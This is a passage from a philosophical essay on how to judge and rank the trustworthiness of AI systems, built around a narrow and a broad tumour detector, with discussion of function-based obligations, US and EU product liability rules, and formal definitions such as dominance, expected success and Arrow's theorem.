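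Kelp and Simion could consistently accept all this and say that they are describing trustworthiness, not recommending that anyone do what gangs and finance directors want. But the policymakers who call for trustworthy AI want systems that the people exposed to them have reason to trust. On Kelp and Simion's account, a system can be perfectly trustworthy while working against those people, so meeting that standard doesn't give them a reason to trust it.

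### Obligations from social practices

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations but derives the obligations of AI systems from social practices. A social practice is a learned pattern of behaviour in which people use shared understandings to coordinate and hold one another to account. For example, telling a patient that a biopsy was positive counts as a diagnosis only when the right sort of person says it in the right setting, and it then gives the patient a claim to treatment. An AI system takes part in the practice if what it does plays the role of such an act or contributes to one. Its obligations are the norms that *should* govern its role, given how its arrival changes what everyone else does. As a first approximation, these are the norms that would best enable the practice to achieve its social function.

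This gives good results for the two clinics that use the same narrow detector. In the first, radiologists look for the common tumours themselves, so the detector's role doesn't require it to find them. In the second, staff send patients home based on its reports, so its role includes giving the all-clear, which should never be given without a check for the most common tumours. The same software therefore does what its role requires in the first clinic but not in the second. This result is harder to get from etiological functions, because the software belongs to the same kind in both clinics.

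Nyrup also disagrees with Simion and Kelp about explanations. A diagnosis not only guides treatment but also helps patients give informed consent and plan their lives. The detector doesn't need to explain the diagnosis if doctors still can, but it acquires an obligation to do so if they rely on it for so much of their thinking that they no longer understand their patients' conditions well enough to explain them.

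Kelp and Simion doubt that the proposal handles the recommender case. If the recommender's social function is to recommend watchable content, it may do that perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup acknowledges that some practices serve unjust ends, and suggests defining social practices so that they must either benefit everyone or let people properly hold each other to account. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos on YouTube might then not count as a social practice, which would leave no practice to supply the missing norm.

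Kelp and Simion also consider a version of Nyrup's proposal on which *moral* norms govern practices and apply to any AI system that takes part. This version would count against the recommender, but it would also give moral duties to factory machines, since they too have taken over human roles, and that does seem implausible. However, Kelp and Simion introduce this version as a possible improvement, and Nyrup's original proposal doesn't need it. The norms of manufacturing may require a welding robot's welds to hold even if the robot isn't a moral agent.

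Their first reply is stronger. Nyrup hasn't yet explained what is wrong with a system that plays its part perfectly in a bad practice. But few people think medical diagnosis is a bad practice, so this does little to weaken the verdicts on the two clinics. The main drawback of Nyrup's approach is that people may disagree about which norms *should* govern a practice, and they can't settle the disagreement by looking up what earlier detectors did.

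### Do functions create obligations at all?

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi objects to inferring obligations from functions. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being and makes her determined to spend her whole life navigating vehicles. She is good at it, and her skill has kept her alive. She therefore has the equivalent of a design function and an etiological function, but no obligation to navigate. Choi sees no reason why the AI in a satellite navigation system should be different.

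Choi considers three defences Simion and Kelp might offer and rejects them all. The first is that the navigation system might have a positive attitude towards navigating well and would be incoherent if it didn't try. But that would make navigating rational, not obligatory. The second is that the system might have to protect its own existence, as one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires, and can do so only by working well. This doesn't explain why it must protect its existence. Answering that it must benefit people because its makers programmed it to do so would assume that design creates obligations, which is the claim in question. A system that survived whether or not it worked would also have no reason to work. The third defence, from virtue ethics, is that a machine might flourish by exercising its core capacities, as people do. Simion and Kelp can't accept this because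 they rejected virtue-based accounts of trustworthiness as too anthropocentric to apply to AI.

Kelp and Simion reply that functional things don't have an unconditional obligation to fulfil their functions. A satellite navigation system that nobody installs never guides anyone, but it violates no obligation because it isn't in normal conditions. One installed in a car that nobody drives doesn't violate any either, because it never functions, even though it is in normal conditions. The only obligation is that the system guide people correctly when it functions normally in normal conditions.

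This sensibly clarifies what the obligation would be, but Choi was asking why there is any obligation at all. Kelp and Simion also use the example of the heart, which clearly should pump blood. It is less clear that "should" expresses an obligation there. We also say that a kitchen knife should be sharp, and by that we mean that a good knife is sharp, not that the knife has an obligation.

Choi's navigator is an imperfect comparison too. It seems wrong for her maker's plans to bind her, mainly because she is a person with a life of her own. A satellite navigation system has no other life for its function to interfere with, so functions could still set standards for machines even though they don't for people.

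If functions set only standards of good and bad working, they can still support judging the narrow detector a worse cancer detector than the broad one. But they can't answer a sceptic who insists that the narrow detector is merely less useful, because that answer requires an obligation to find common tumours. That obligation is easier to find among the people who make, sell and use detectors.

### Which kind does a system belong to?

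Step 3 of the argument from functions depends on calling the narrow detector a cancer detector, but its makers would call it a rare-tumour detector. Both descriptions are accurate, as are "medical device" and "piece of software". The detector misses most of the clinic's tumours, which counts against it as a cancer detector, but it is slightly better than the broad detector at detecting rare ones.

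The same problem arises with a dull knife. It is a bad knife, even if its designer made it dull on purpose, but it may be an excellent stage prop. The blade's physical properties don't determine whether we should describe it as a knife or a prop.

Simion and Kelp could answer that a product's kind depends on its history, so a maker can't create a new kind just by printing a new label. People would have to have kept making earlier rare-tumour detectors because they found rare tumours. This would stop the crudest evasions. But many real products have specialised histories, and specialised lines usually branch off from general ones. If rare-tumour detectors had been on sale for ten years, the narrow detector would belong both to that line and to the line of cancer detectors, and each history would give it a different etiological function.

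Alternatively, the person making the judgement could say what kind of detector they are judging it as. The narrow detector would be less trustworthy *as a cancer detector* and more trustworthy *as a rare-tumour detector*, which fits what Kelp and Simion say about babysitters and gang members. Both claims seem true, but a clinic still has to know which one matters to it. That depends on what the clinic needs the detector for, and history only adds detail.

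Makers should not decide what kind of system theirs is judged as, because they could define the kind as narrowly as the specification. A firm whose detector missed rare tumours could call it a common-tumour detector, and a firm whose detector worked on only one make of scanner could name that scanner in the product description. Each system would then be a flawless member of its kind.

### The first system of a new kind

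A system gets its etiological function from the history of earlier systems of its kind, so the first system of a new kind has only its design function. Suppose two firms had launched the world's first cancer detectors on the same day, and the detectors performed exactly as the narrow and broad detectors do. Neither would have had an etiological function, and both would have met their design obligations. On this account, they would have been equally trustworthy.

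Twenty years later, after hospitals had bought many detectors that found common tumours, an unchanged copy of the first firm's product would count as less trustworthy than its rival. But a patient whose common tumour it missed on the first day had the same complaint as one whose tumour it missed twenty years later, so it is odd if only the later complaint is about trustworthiness.

A defender could say that the first cancer detector already belonged to an older and wider kind with a long history, such as diagnostic instruments. But that kind also includes thermometers, which don't detect tumours, and the wider the kind, the less its history has to do with common tumours.

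Nyrup's approach does better with new inventions. Radiologists were reading scans long before software did, so the practice already had norms when the first detector arrived. The approach would help less when a system starts an entirely new practice, because people would have to work out the norms with little guidance from earlier machines or human experts.

### Product liability in the United States

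Courts can't wait for philosophers to agree about kinds, because people are injured by products that do exactly what their designers intended. In the United States, an influential statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products liability distinguishes three categories of defect. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its rules become law only where courts or legislatures adopt them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, reproduces the definitions in section 2:

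- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if everyone involved took all possible care.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has inadequate instructions or warnings when reasonable ones could have reduced or avoided those risks, and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe.

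For manufacturing defects, the specification is the standard. CALI illustrates this with a case that the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2007. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of his new Ford pickup truck, and he and Ford disputed whether the rear axle assembly came apart before the crash and caused it or came apart because of it. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that a manufacturing defect has to involve a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. Without that requirement, the jurors might have blamed the truck's design, which requires different evidence. Neither the narrow detector nor the broad one has a manufacturing defect, since both match their designs.

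A claim that a product's design is defective has to appeal to something other than the specification. In a concurring opinion in *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, Judge Zarella (2016) of the Supreme Court of Connecticut quotes the Restatement's comment that when a product meets its maker's specifications, "it is necessary to go outside those specifications" to decide whether it is defective. A finding of defective design applies to the whole product line, not just one unit.

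American courts first tried judging designs by ordinary consumers' expectations. Zarella argues that this gave juries little guidance, because consumers often don't know how safe a complicated product ought to be. Few people, for example, have experienced an airbag going off. New products were especially difficult to judge, since consumers hadn't yet formed settled expectations of them. The first cancer detector poses much the same problem for etiological functions.

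The alternative-design test avoids it by comparing the product with what its makers could reasonably have built. Jurors can weigh how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, what warnings came with the product, what consumers expected, and how the alternative would have affected safety, cost and usefulness. Zarella wanted Connecticut to adopt this test as its standard, but only one colleague joined his opinion, and the majority kept the state's existing tests. CALI notes that requiring an alternative design has been controversial, partly because it seems to put the burden of providing one on the injured person.

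For a clinic that screens for all tumours, the broad detector would be strong evidence of a reasonable alternative, because it finds far more tumours overall and its makers have shown that it is feasible. Jurors would also want to know what it cost to build. For a second reader that looks only for rare tumours, the broad detector would be slightly worse than the original. The verdict depends on which uses the makers could foresee.

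The rule about warnings may be an even better fit. If staff send patients home because a report reads "no tumour found", they could have learned from the added words "rare tumours only" that nobody had checked for common tumours. The makers would then be liable for omitting those words, even if building a specialised detector was not wrong in itself. A court would still need to decide whether the detector caused the harm, since it failed to reveal the cancer but did not cause it.

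### The European Union's new rules

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product, including software, is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Under the directive's preamble, in the text from the Council of the EU, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not those of any particular person. A patient therefore doesn't need to have read the specification, and the makers can't defend themselves merely by showing that the clinic had. A contract between the makers and the clinic can't take away the patient's right to compensation either. The preamble also separates safety from fitness for use, which resembles the distinction between an untrustworthy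 detector and a merely less useful one. A detector that took all day to read a scan might be unfit for a busy clinic without being unsafe.

Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including how the makers present the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of the people it is for. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they also have to consider its failure to do so. The Council's example is a smoke alarm. If the alarm stays silent, people are hurt because they depended on it for a warning, even though it didn't start the fire. A court might treat a tumour detector the same way because it is similar, although the preamble doesn't mention tumour detectors.

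Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a firm sold the narrow detector as a general tumour detector and mentioned in a footnote that it ignored common tumours, the product would probably still be defective. A firm that openly sold it as a second reader for rare tumours would be in a better position, because the public would be entitled to expect something different from it. It might be hard to distinguish describing a product's purpose from warning about its dangers. Courts also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an overworked clinic coming to use the second reader as its only one.

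Under the directive, a product also isn't defective solely because a better one is or becomes available. The Council's reasons for this rule are consumer choice, innovation and access to new technologies. A patient with a common tumour therefore couldn't win just by showing that the broad detector would have found it. She would have to show that people were entitled to expect the narrow detector to find it. The American rule differs less than it seems to, because a claimant usually has to identify a safer alternative but must also show that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

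These rules apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers earlier products. A narrow detector that went on the market in November 2026 would remain under the old rules unless a later change was substantial enough to make it a new product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland hadn't published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

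The United Kingdom may follow. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to treat software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

American and European courts can both find a product defective even though it meets its specification, but their tests for defects are not meant to rank the products that pass. If one firm honestly sold the narrow detector for rare tumours and another sold the broad detector for general screening, both might be free of liability. A court would then have no reason to decide which detector deserved more trust.

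## How is "more trustworthy than" defined?

Philosophers and logicians have proposed several definitions of "more trustworthy than". Most give the same ranking when one system is better at everything. But the choice of definition matters to a clinic comparing two tumour detectors that are both legal to sell, a narrow one that is better at finding rare tumours and a broad one that is better at finding common tumours.

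### Distance from maximal trustworthiness

Simion and Kelp call a system maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations to do that task. On their definition, the closer a system comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. This ranks systems without giving units, so we can say that the narrow detector is more trustworthy than the broad one at finding rare tumours, but not that it is, say, 5% more trustworthy.

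Simion and Kelp judge a system as a whole by its breadth and depth. Breadth is how many tasks the system is trustworthy at, and depth is how close it comes to maximum trustworthiness at each. The broad detector has more breadth, while the narrow detector has slightly more depth at its only task.

Whether people can call a system trustworthy without qualification depends on the context, which determines the relevant tasks and how strong the system's disposition must be at each one. The relevant tasks depend partly on who is speaking, since a doctor's patients may care about different tasks from the people who run her hospital. If the clinic requires 90% on both common and rare tumours, the broad detector passes and the narrow one fails. If it requires 95%, both fail, but the broad detector is closer to passing.

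Simion and Kelp also allow systems to qualify as trustworthy in different ways, because a context can make more than one set of tasks relevant. A hospital group might accept a detector either for general screening or as a second reader for rare tumours. With a threshold of 90%, both detectors would then be trustworthy, but the group still would not know which was more trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp's definition lacks a rule for trading breadth against depth. Suppose a generalist detector finds 90% of each of ten types of tumour, while a specialist finds 99% of each of eight types and none of the other two. If we add up how far each falls short of 100%, the generalist is closer to the maximum, with a total shortfall of 100 percentage points against 208. If we count the types on which each detector reaches 95%, the specialist is ahead by eight to zero. The definition is compatible with both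 methods.

The missing rule makes less difference to the clinic. The narrow detector falls short by 100 points on common tumours and 3 on rare ones, and the broad detector falls short by 8 on each. The broad detector is closer to the maximum whether we add the shortfalls (16 against 103) or compare only the largest ones (8 against 100). A weighted sum would favour the narrow detector only if we gave common tumours about a twentieth of the total weight or less.

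### Dominance

We can avoid weights by ranking one system above another only when it dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every kind of case and better on at least one. Simion and Kelp's original pair probably meets this condition, because their normal detector finds garden-variety tumours that the flawed one can't, and nothing in the example suggests that it is worse at anything else. This may be why the intuition about that pair is so strong.

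Neither of the clinic's detectors dominates the other, because each is better on one kind of tumour. If the narrow detector found only 92% of rare tumours, the broad one would dominate it. A difference of 15 tumours therefore leaves the pair unranked, despite a difference of 644 in the other direction.

When one system does dominate another, a buyer can safely choose it without knowing the operational profile. A system that does at least as well on every kind of case will succeed at least as often overall, however common each kind turns out to be. Conversely, a system that does at least as well under every possible profile must do at least as well on each kind of case, since one possible profile consists entirely of that kind.

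Dominance becomes rare as the number of kinds of case grows. Suppose two systems are equally good on average, and each has an even chance of being better on any given kind of case, independently of the others. With two kinds, one system will be better on both half the time, but with ten kinds, one will be better on all of them only once in 512 times. Differences between real systems are not random like this, and a much better system may be better at nearly everything, but a single exception is enough to prevent a ranking.

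An evaluator can also create dominance by merging categories. If the clinic counts only "tumours", the broad detector dominates by 92% to 29.1%. But the 29.1% depends on the clinic's mix of cases, and at the referral hospital the narrow detector would dominate by the same method. The result still depends on an operational profile after the categories are merged, but this is easier to forget.

### Expected success

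The operational profile can instead go into the definition openly. A system's expected success is the sum, over all kinds of case, of how often each kind occurs multiplied by how often the system succeeds on it:

expected success = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

On this definition, one system is more trustworthy than another if its expected success is higher. Expected success is the sum of p × s over all kinds of case, where p is the frequency of a kind of case and s is the system's success rate on that kind. This definition suits the predictive sense of trust.

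Let r be the share of tumours that are rare. The narrow detector finds 0.97 of the rare tumours and none of the others, so its expected success is 0.97r. The broad detector finds 0.92 of both kinds, so its expected success is 0.92 whatever r is. The narrow detector has the higher expected success only when r exceeds 0.92 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.948.

| Share of tumours that are rare | Narrow detector | Broad detector |
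|---|---|---|
| 30% (the clinic) | 29.1% | 92% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 92% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 92% |
| 95% | 92.15% | 92% |
| 100% | 97% | 92% |

The clinic needs only a rough estimate of its mix of cases. If the share of rare tumours were 60% instead of the 30% in its records, the broad detector would still do much better. Even a hospital that specialised in rare tumours would do better with the broad detector if one tumour in ten were common.

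This calculation treats all missed tumours as equally bad, which may be wrong if rare tumours are deadlier or if doctors are less likely to catch them by other means. At the clinic, the narrow detector's 15 extra rare tumours outweigh the broad detector's 644 extra common ones only if finding a rare tumour is more than about 43 times as valuable as finding a common one (644/15). At a hospital where 90% of tumours were rare, it would have to be only slightly more than twice as valuable, and a doctor might reasonably think that it was.

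Expected success therefore gives a definite ranking when dominance does not, but only after someone has supplied frequencies and, if some failures are worse than others, weights. The clinic can take the frequencies from its records, but the weights are a judgement about patients' lives that records of past cases cannot supply.

### Systems that keep the same contracts

A buyer could try to avoid these judgements by asking only whether each system keeps the promises made for it. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025), Jacovi and colleagues defined trustworthiness in 2021 as an AI system's capability to fulfil explicit commitments set in advance, which they call contracts. Their examples include accuracy and transparency. The idea comes partly from Hawley's work on trust and commitment.

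Ferrario calls the collection of contracts that a system has to keep its trustworthiness profile. One contract might require accuracy above 90%, another might limit false positives to 7.5% in every demographic group, and a third might require the system to be running 99.9% of the time over any 30 days. A separate function gives the system's trustworthiness level, which is a number for how well it is keeping its contracts at a given time. In Ferrario's toy example, where accuracy is the only contract, the level is:

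- 1 if accuracy is at least 90%
- 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%
- 0 if accuracy is below 70%

Ferrario asks when two AI systems are the same system, rather than which is better. He answers that two systems of the same kind are identical, as members of that kind, if they have the same trustworthiness profile and the same trustworthiness level, even if they differ internally. In his example, two parcel-sorting machines use different models and may differ in accuracy and reliability, but their overall trustworthiness levels are equal, and they count as the same sorting robot. He adds that management finds this hard to accept because the machines cost different amounts to design and maintain.

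On this approach, two systems that fully keep the same contracts may be impossible to rank. In the toy example, systems with 91% and 99% accuracy both have a level of 1. If accuracy is the only contract, they are identical as systems of that kind, not just equally trustworthy. Yet a drop in accuracy from 90% to 89.9% lowers the level to 0.5, where it remains even if accuracy falls to 70%.

Ferrario doesn't claim that the toy function is right, so he could use a finer one. If the level equaled accuracy, 99% would rank above 91%. But the contract would no longer explain the ranking, because both systems fulfill it. The ranking would depend on the view that more accuracy is better even after a system has fulfilled its contract.

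A finer function would also make it harder to say when a system has remained the same. Every small change in accuracy would change the system's level, and Ferrario's theory would then treat it as a different system. He wants a function that stays stable through small variations, so a coarse scale suits his purpose better, although it is worse for ranking systems.

The two detectors have different contracts because their specifications differ. Ferrario assumes that people comparing two systems have already formulated the contracts and the function in the same way, so the clinic would have to write a common contract first. If that contract required finding 90% of all tumours, the broad detector would get a level of 1 and the narrow detector 0 on a scale like Ferrario's. If it required finding 90% of rare tumours, and both were considered as rare-tumour detectors, both would get 1, although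 the broad detector also finds 644 common tumours and the narrow one finds none. The result therefore depends on the clinic's judgement about which tumours matter, which a contract can record but can't replace.

### Comparison with a trusted system

Another approach is to start with a system that people already trust and ask whether a second one preserves what made the first trustworthy. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, define four ways a copy might do this. They use "copy" broadly, to include a system trained on the same data as the original with a different learning algorithm, or on different data with the same algorithm.

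The opening example is a bank's credit-scoring model, M1, which performs well but discriminates against some subgroups based on ethnicity and marital status. The bank trains a second model, M2, on the same historical data with different settings. It also retrains M1 on a local branch's data to produce M3 for use there. Both M2 and M3 are copies of M1, and the bank needs to know whether its trust in M1 should extend to them.

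For each applicant, a model gives a probability to every possible outcome. Somebody has to choose which outcomes are relevant, and the definitions then compare the two models' probabilities:

- A copy is *justifiably trustworthy* if it gives every outcome the same probability as the original does.
- It is *equally trustworthy* if it gives every relevant outcome the same probability.
- It is *weakly trustworthy* if it gives every relevant outcome at least the original's probability, and the two models give zero probability to exactly the same outcomes.
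- It is *almost trustworthy* if it gives every relevant outcome at least the original's probability, with no condition about zeros.

The figures below are invented to show how this might work for one applicant, with default as the only relevant outcome.

| Model | Default | Late payment | Payment on time | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 70% | |
| Copy A | 10% | 20% | 70% | justifiably trustworthy |
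| Copy B | 10% | 30% | 60% | equally and weakly trustworthy |
| Copy C | 15% | 20% | 65% | weakly trustworthy |
| Copy D | 15% | 0% | 85% | almost trustworthy |

A justifiably trustworthy copy satisfies the other three definitions, and any copy that satisfies one of them is at least almost trustworthy. Equal and weak trustworthiness don't imply each other. If copy B moved all of its 30% for late payment to payment on time, it would still be equally trustworthy, but it would no longer be weakly trustworthy because late payment would have zero probability in the copy but not in the original. If every outcome is relevant, all four definitions are equivalent, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and a copy can't raise one without lowering another.

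Ceragioli and Primiero justify the two looser definitions as a precaution. They imagine diagnostic software that slightly overestimates the probability of moderate to extreme hepatitis. The error may be acceptable if doctors use the software only to suggest further tests. But the definitions don't require the overestimate to be slight. A credit model that gave every applicant a 100% probability of default would be almost trustworthy with respect to any original, even though a bank using it would never lend. An applicant would also object to the choice of relevant outcome. If payment on time were the relevant outcome, copy C would fail even the loosest definition, since it lowers that probability from 70% to 65%.

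Small departures can also accumulate. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two systems can start out identical, go through an endless series of almost trustworthy copies, and never match again. For example, two models might both give an applicant a 10% probability of default and a 90% probability of repayment. Each copy in one series moves half of the remaining probability of repayment to default, and each copy in the other moves a third. After two rounds, the probability of default is 77.5% in the first series and 60% in the second, even though every copy was almost trustworthy with respect to the model before it.

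None of these relations can make up for a bad original. A perfect copy of M1 would be justifiably trustworthy even though it would discriminate against exactly the same people. Ceragioli and Primiero acknowledge that preserving a system's ethical properties may require special precautions. The relations are more useful when the original is known to be fair. If a copy with a different learning algorithm is equally fair after training on the same data, that is some evidence that the fairness came from the data rather than from a safeguard in the original algorithm.

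The clinic's detectors come from different makers and aren't copies of each other, but we can apply the same tests to them. Let "tumour" be the relevant output, and treat a report of a tumour as a probability of 100% and a clear report as 0%. To be almost trustworthy over a set of scans, a detector must report a tumour on every scan where the reference detector does. The narrow detector fails this test against the broad one on 644 common tumours, and the broad detector fails it against the narrow one on at least 15 rare tumours. Neither is almost trustworthy with respect to the other, so the loosest of the four definitions doesn't rank them, and neither does dominance.

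### Trustworthy to whom?

People may also rank the same two systems differently because they depend on them for different things. Smart, Hall and Boniface discuss this problem in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* for national identity systems, which must serve citizens with very different interests. They write that most theorists hold that trustworthiness is relative to particular people. A military drone, for example, seems trustworthy to its own side but not to the enemy.

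Most of the apparent conflict between patients over the two detectors disappears once we consider what patients know when they have to rely on one. The narrow detector would find a rare tumour with a probability of 97%, compared with 92% for the broad one, but it would never find a common tumour. Patients don't know in advance which kind they have. A typical patient with an undiagnosed tumour at the clinic has a 30% chance that it is rare, so she should prefer the broad detector, and so should everybody else in her position. A patient with a family history of a rare cancer should prefer the narrow one only if she is about 95% sure that any tumour she has will be rare.

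The lender and the applicant in the credit example disagree more deeply, because more information about the model wouldn't make them agree. Both know which side of the transaction they are on, and a model that overestimates the risk of default protects the lender but harms the applicant.

Smart and colleagues think that a system could nevertheless be trustworthy without qualification. On their account, trustworthy systems minimise the errors in what people expect of them, either by meeting the expectations or by correcting them. The drone never leads enemy soldiers to expect its help, so refusing to help them doesn't violate their trust. A system is trustworthy in the absolute sense if it treats all such errors as equally important, whoever makes them.

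This account explains why a label reading "rare tumours only" matters so much. Staff who expect the narrow detector to find every tumour will be wrong 709 times, while staff who have read the label and expect it to find only the rare ones will be wrong 9 times. Staff who expect the broad detector to find every tumour will be wrong 80 times. But if the account is used to rank detectors by a simple count of these errors, the labelled narrow detector oddly comes out as more trustworthy than the broad one, even though it finds 629 fewer tumours. A detector that openly declined every scan would rank above both, because it would cause no errors. Simion and Kelp's refusing car raises the same difficulty for Hawley. Avoiding false expectations is part of being trustworthy, but anyone comparing two systems also has to consider how much people can rely on each one to do.

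### Combining several criteria

A clinic may want to consider all of these things, along with false alarms, robustness and how well the detector explains its results. It could give each system one vote for every criterion on which it does better. With only two systems, this always produces a winner or a tie, but the result depends on how the clinic divides up the criteria. If common and rare tumours count as one criterion each, the detectors tie. If the clinic instead counts 5 common types and 20 rare types separately, and each detector's success rate is the same for every type within a group, the narrow detector wins by 20 votes to 5. It wins even though it still misses 709 tumours, because every type has the same weight, however few patients have it.

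Voting can fail altogether with three or more systems. Suppose the clinic is considering detectors X, Y and Z, and ranks them as follows:

- tumours found: X, then Y, then Z
- robustness to a new scanner: Y, then Z, then X
- quality of explanations: Z, then X, then Y

Detector X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Whichever detector the clinic picks, another is better on most criteria.

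No other voting method would avoid every problem of this sort. Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that also applies when the voters are criteria and the candidates are AI systems. Suppose a method must produce a complete and consistent ranking from any set of separate rankings, put one system above another whenever every criterion does, and rank any two systems without regard to how a third performs. With three or more systems, the only methods that meet these conditions let a single criterion decide the ranking.

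Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use only the order of the systems on each criterion. A weighted average avoids it by also using the size of the differences, so a lead of 92 points on common tumours can count for more than a lead of 5 points on rare ones. This is reasonable when the criteria have a common unit. Expected success is measured in tumours found, and its weights aren't arbitrary because they come from the operational profile. But tumours found and clear explanations have no common unit. A clinic that averages its scores for the two is deciding, even if unintentionally, how many missed tumours a better explanation is worth. Averaging scores over several benchmarks involves the same kind of decision.

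The clinic often won't need exact weights. It can work out which weights would change the ranking and ask whether any reasonable person would defend them. The broad detector ranks higher unless a rare tumour counts for more than about 43 common ones, and few doctors would give it that much weight. Doctors who disagree about whether the right figure is 1 or 10 could still agree on which detector to buy.

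For other pairs, different reasonable weights give opposite answers. Suppose a third detector finds all 700 common tumours and 220 of the rare ones. It finds as many tumours in total as the broad detector, but 56 more common ones and 56 fewer rare ones. Anyone who thinks a rare tumour matters even slightly more than a common one will prefer the broad detector, and anyone who thinks the opposite will prefer the third. If the clinic has no good reason to favour either view, it has no good reason to call either detector more trustworthy. A weighted score that put one of them ahead would only reflect an arbitrary choice of weights.

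## Does covering more cases always make a system more trustworthy?

The broad detector ranks higher because it covers more cases, so a buyer might conclude that a system deserves more trust with every kind of case its makers add. Choi similarly argues that a system disposed to do more than its duty is more trustworthy than one disposed to do only its duty.

### Doing more than duty requires

Choi imagines two AI devices that are equally disposed to navigate vehicles. Only device A is obligated to navigate, so device B's navigating is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Choi thinks B is at least as trustworthy at navigating as A, and seems more so. On Simion and Kelp's account, B's navigating doesn't count toward its trustworthiness, because B has no obligation to navigate.

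The claim that B is at least as trustworthy is plausible, since drivers who depend on either device will arrive equally often. The claim that B is more trustworthy is harder to justify. A volunteer deserves more praise than an employee who does the same job equally well, but the people who need the job done have no more reason to depend on the volunteer, and may have less, because she can stop whenever she likes.

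Kelp and Simion had argued elsewhere that an act has nothing to do with trustworthiness if nobody could properly feel betrayed when it isn't done. Choi replies that betrayal is a poor test because it fails for some duties too. Suppose the rich ought to give to the poor, although the poor have no right to the money. A rich man who gives nothing does wrong, but the poor can't properly feel betrayed. This example counts against the test if one accepts that the poor have no such right, but it doesn't show that going beyond duty adds to trustworthiness.

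Choi also has to show that an AI system could go beyond its duty, since on the function account its duty is to do whatever its makers or its history selected it for. His example is an artificial general intelligence that picks up new functions from its surroundings, some of which help people in need. A simpler example would work too, such as a tumour detector that turned out to also flag broken ribs.

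Kelp and Simion answer that most philosophers who write about supererogation believe there is some obligation to perform the acts in question. Some deny that any act goes beyond duty. Others accept an obligation but add that people have an excuse for not meeting it, or that enforcing it would make no sense. Choi's objection has force only on a third view, that there is no obligation at all. Kelp and Simion cite the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* to support their claim that the second view is the most common. That may shift the burden of proof to Choi, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

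Kelp and Simion's example of two nurseries supports their view better. In it, giving children extra fruit can count towards a nursery's trustworthiness, but giving them stickers can't. They add that the fruit may stop counting if the nursery gives too much, since it is unclear that parents would prefer one that gave their children "one too many apples". A tumour detector could likewise cover too many cases by reporting every harmless cyst.

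The nursery example shows that not every extra makes a system more trustworthy, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Kelp and Simion's reply. They reject the third view partly because they want to keep the principle that we ought to promote value, and they grant that the stickers have slight value. If we ought to promote value, the nursery that hands out stickers meets one more obligation than its rival and should be slightly more trustworthy, yet they judge the two equally trustworthy. They would have to say either that the obligation is too small to notice or that the principle doesn't apply to trifles.

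The nursery examples also don't show that an extra counts only if the nursery was already obliged to provide it. Suppose that for ten years a nursery has stayed open whenever a parent's train was late, although its contract and local custom allow it to close on time. Commuting parents would call it more trustworthy than a nursery that locks its doors at six. Kelp and Simion might say that the nursery now owes parents the late hours. That could be right, but the obligation would come from the parents' dependence on those hours, not from what nurseries are for.

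Dependence also explains the example of the stickers, since people don't rely on them when planning their week. On this view, extra coverage makes a system more trustworthy when people can safely depend on it, not merely when it exists.

### Knowing one's limits

On Hawley's account, trustworthy people avoid commitments they can't keep, which can mean agreeing to do less. A colleague who agrees to ten tasks and finishes five does as much work as one who agrees to five and finishes them all, but the first lets down five people who planned around the unfinished work.

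Karen Jones explains this caution more fully in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. In her account, people count on someone when their plans rely on an expectation that will leave them worse off if it proves false. A person has *basic* trustworthiness towards someone in a given area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that they are counting on her as a compelling reason to act. *Rich* trustworthiness also requires her to signal reliably what others can count on her for. She has to know the limits of her competence to do this without overstating or hiding her skills.

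Jones points out that people send such signals whether or not they mean to, because others interpret their behavior in light of shared expectations. A trustworthy person sometimes has to correct the signal. For example, someone in a white coat who has come to a hospital ward to fix the printer should say they aren't a doctor when a patient starts describing chest pains.

A tumour detector can't treat anyone's dependence as a reason, so on Jones's account it lacks even basic trustworthiness. But the point about signals still applies to it. The makers of the narrow detector have to correct the impression that a bare "no tumour found" gives, even if they never say anything false.

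Jones's account offers a better defence of narrow systems than the reply that nobody promised to find common tumours. Jones writes that people have a "patchwork of competences" and that lacking competence in many areas isn't a moral failing. By that standard, there is nothing wrong with a detector that finds only rare tumours, provided that everyone who uses it knows this. But the account doesn't favour narrowness as such. A firm that labelled the broad detector "rare tumours only", perhaps to limit its legal exposure, would be hiding the detector's ability to find common ones. Staff who believed the label might ignore the 644 common tumours that it found.

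### The same detector with and without a referral

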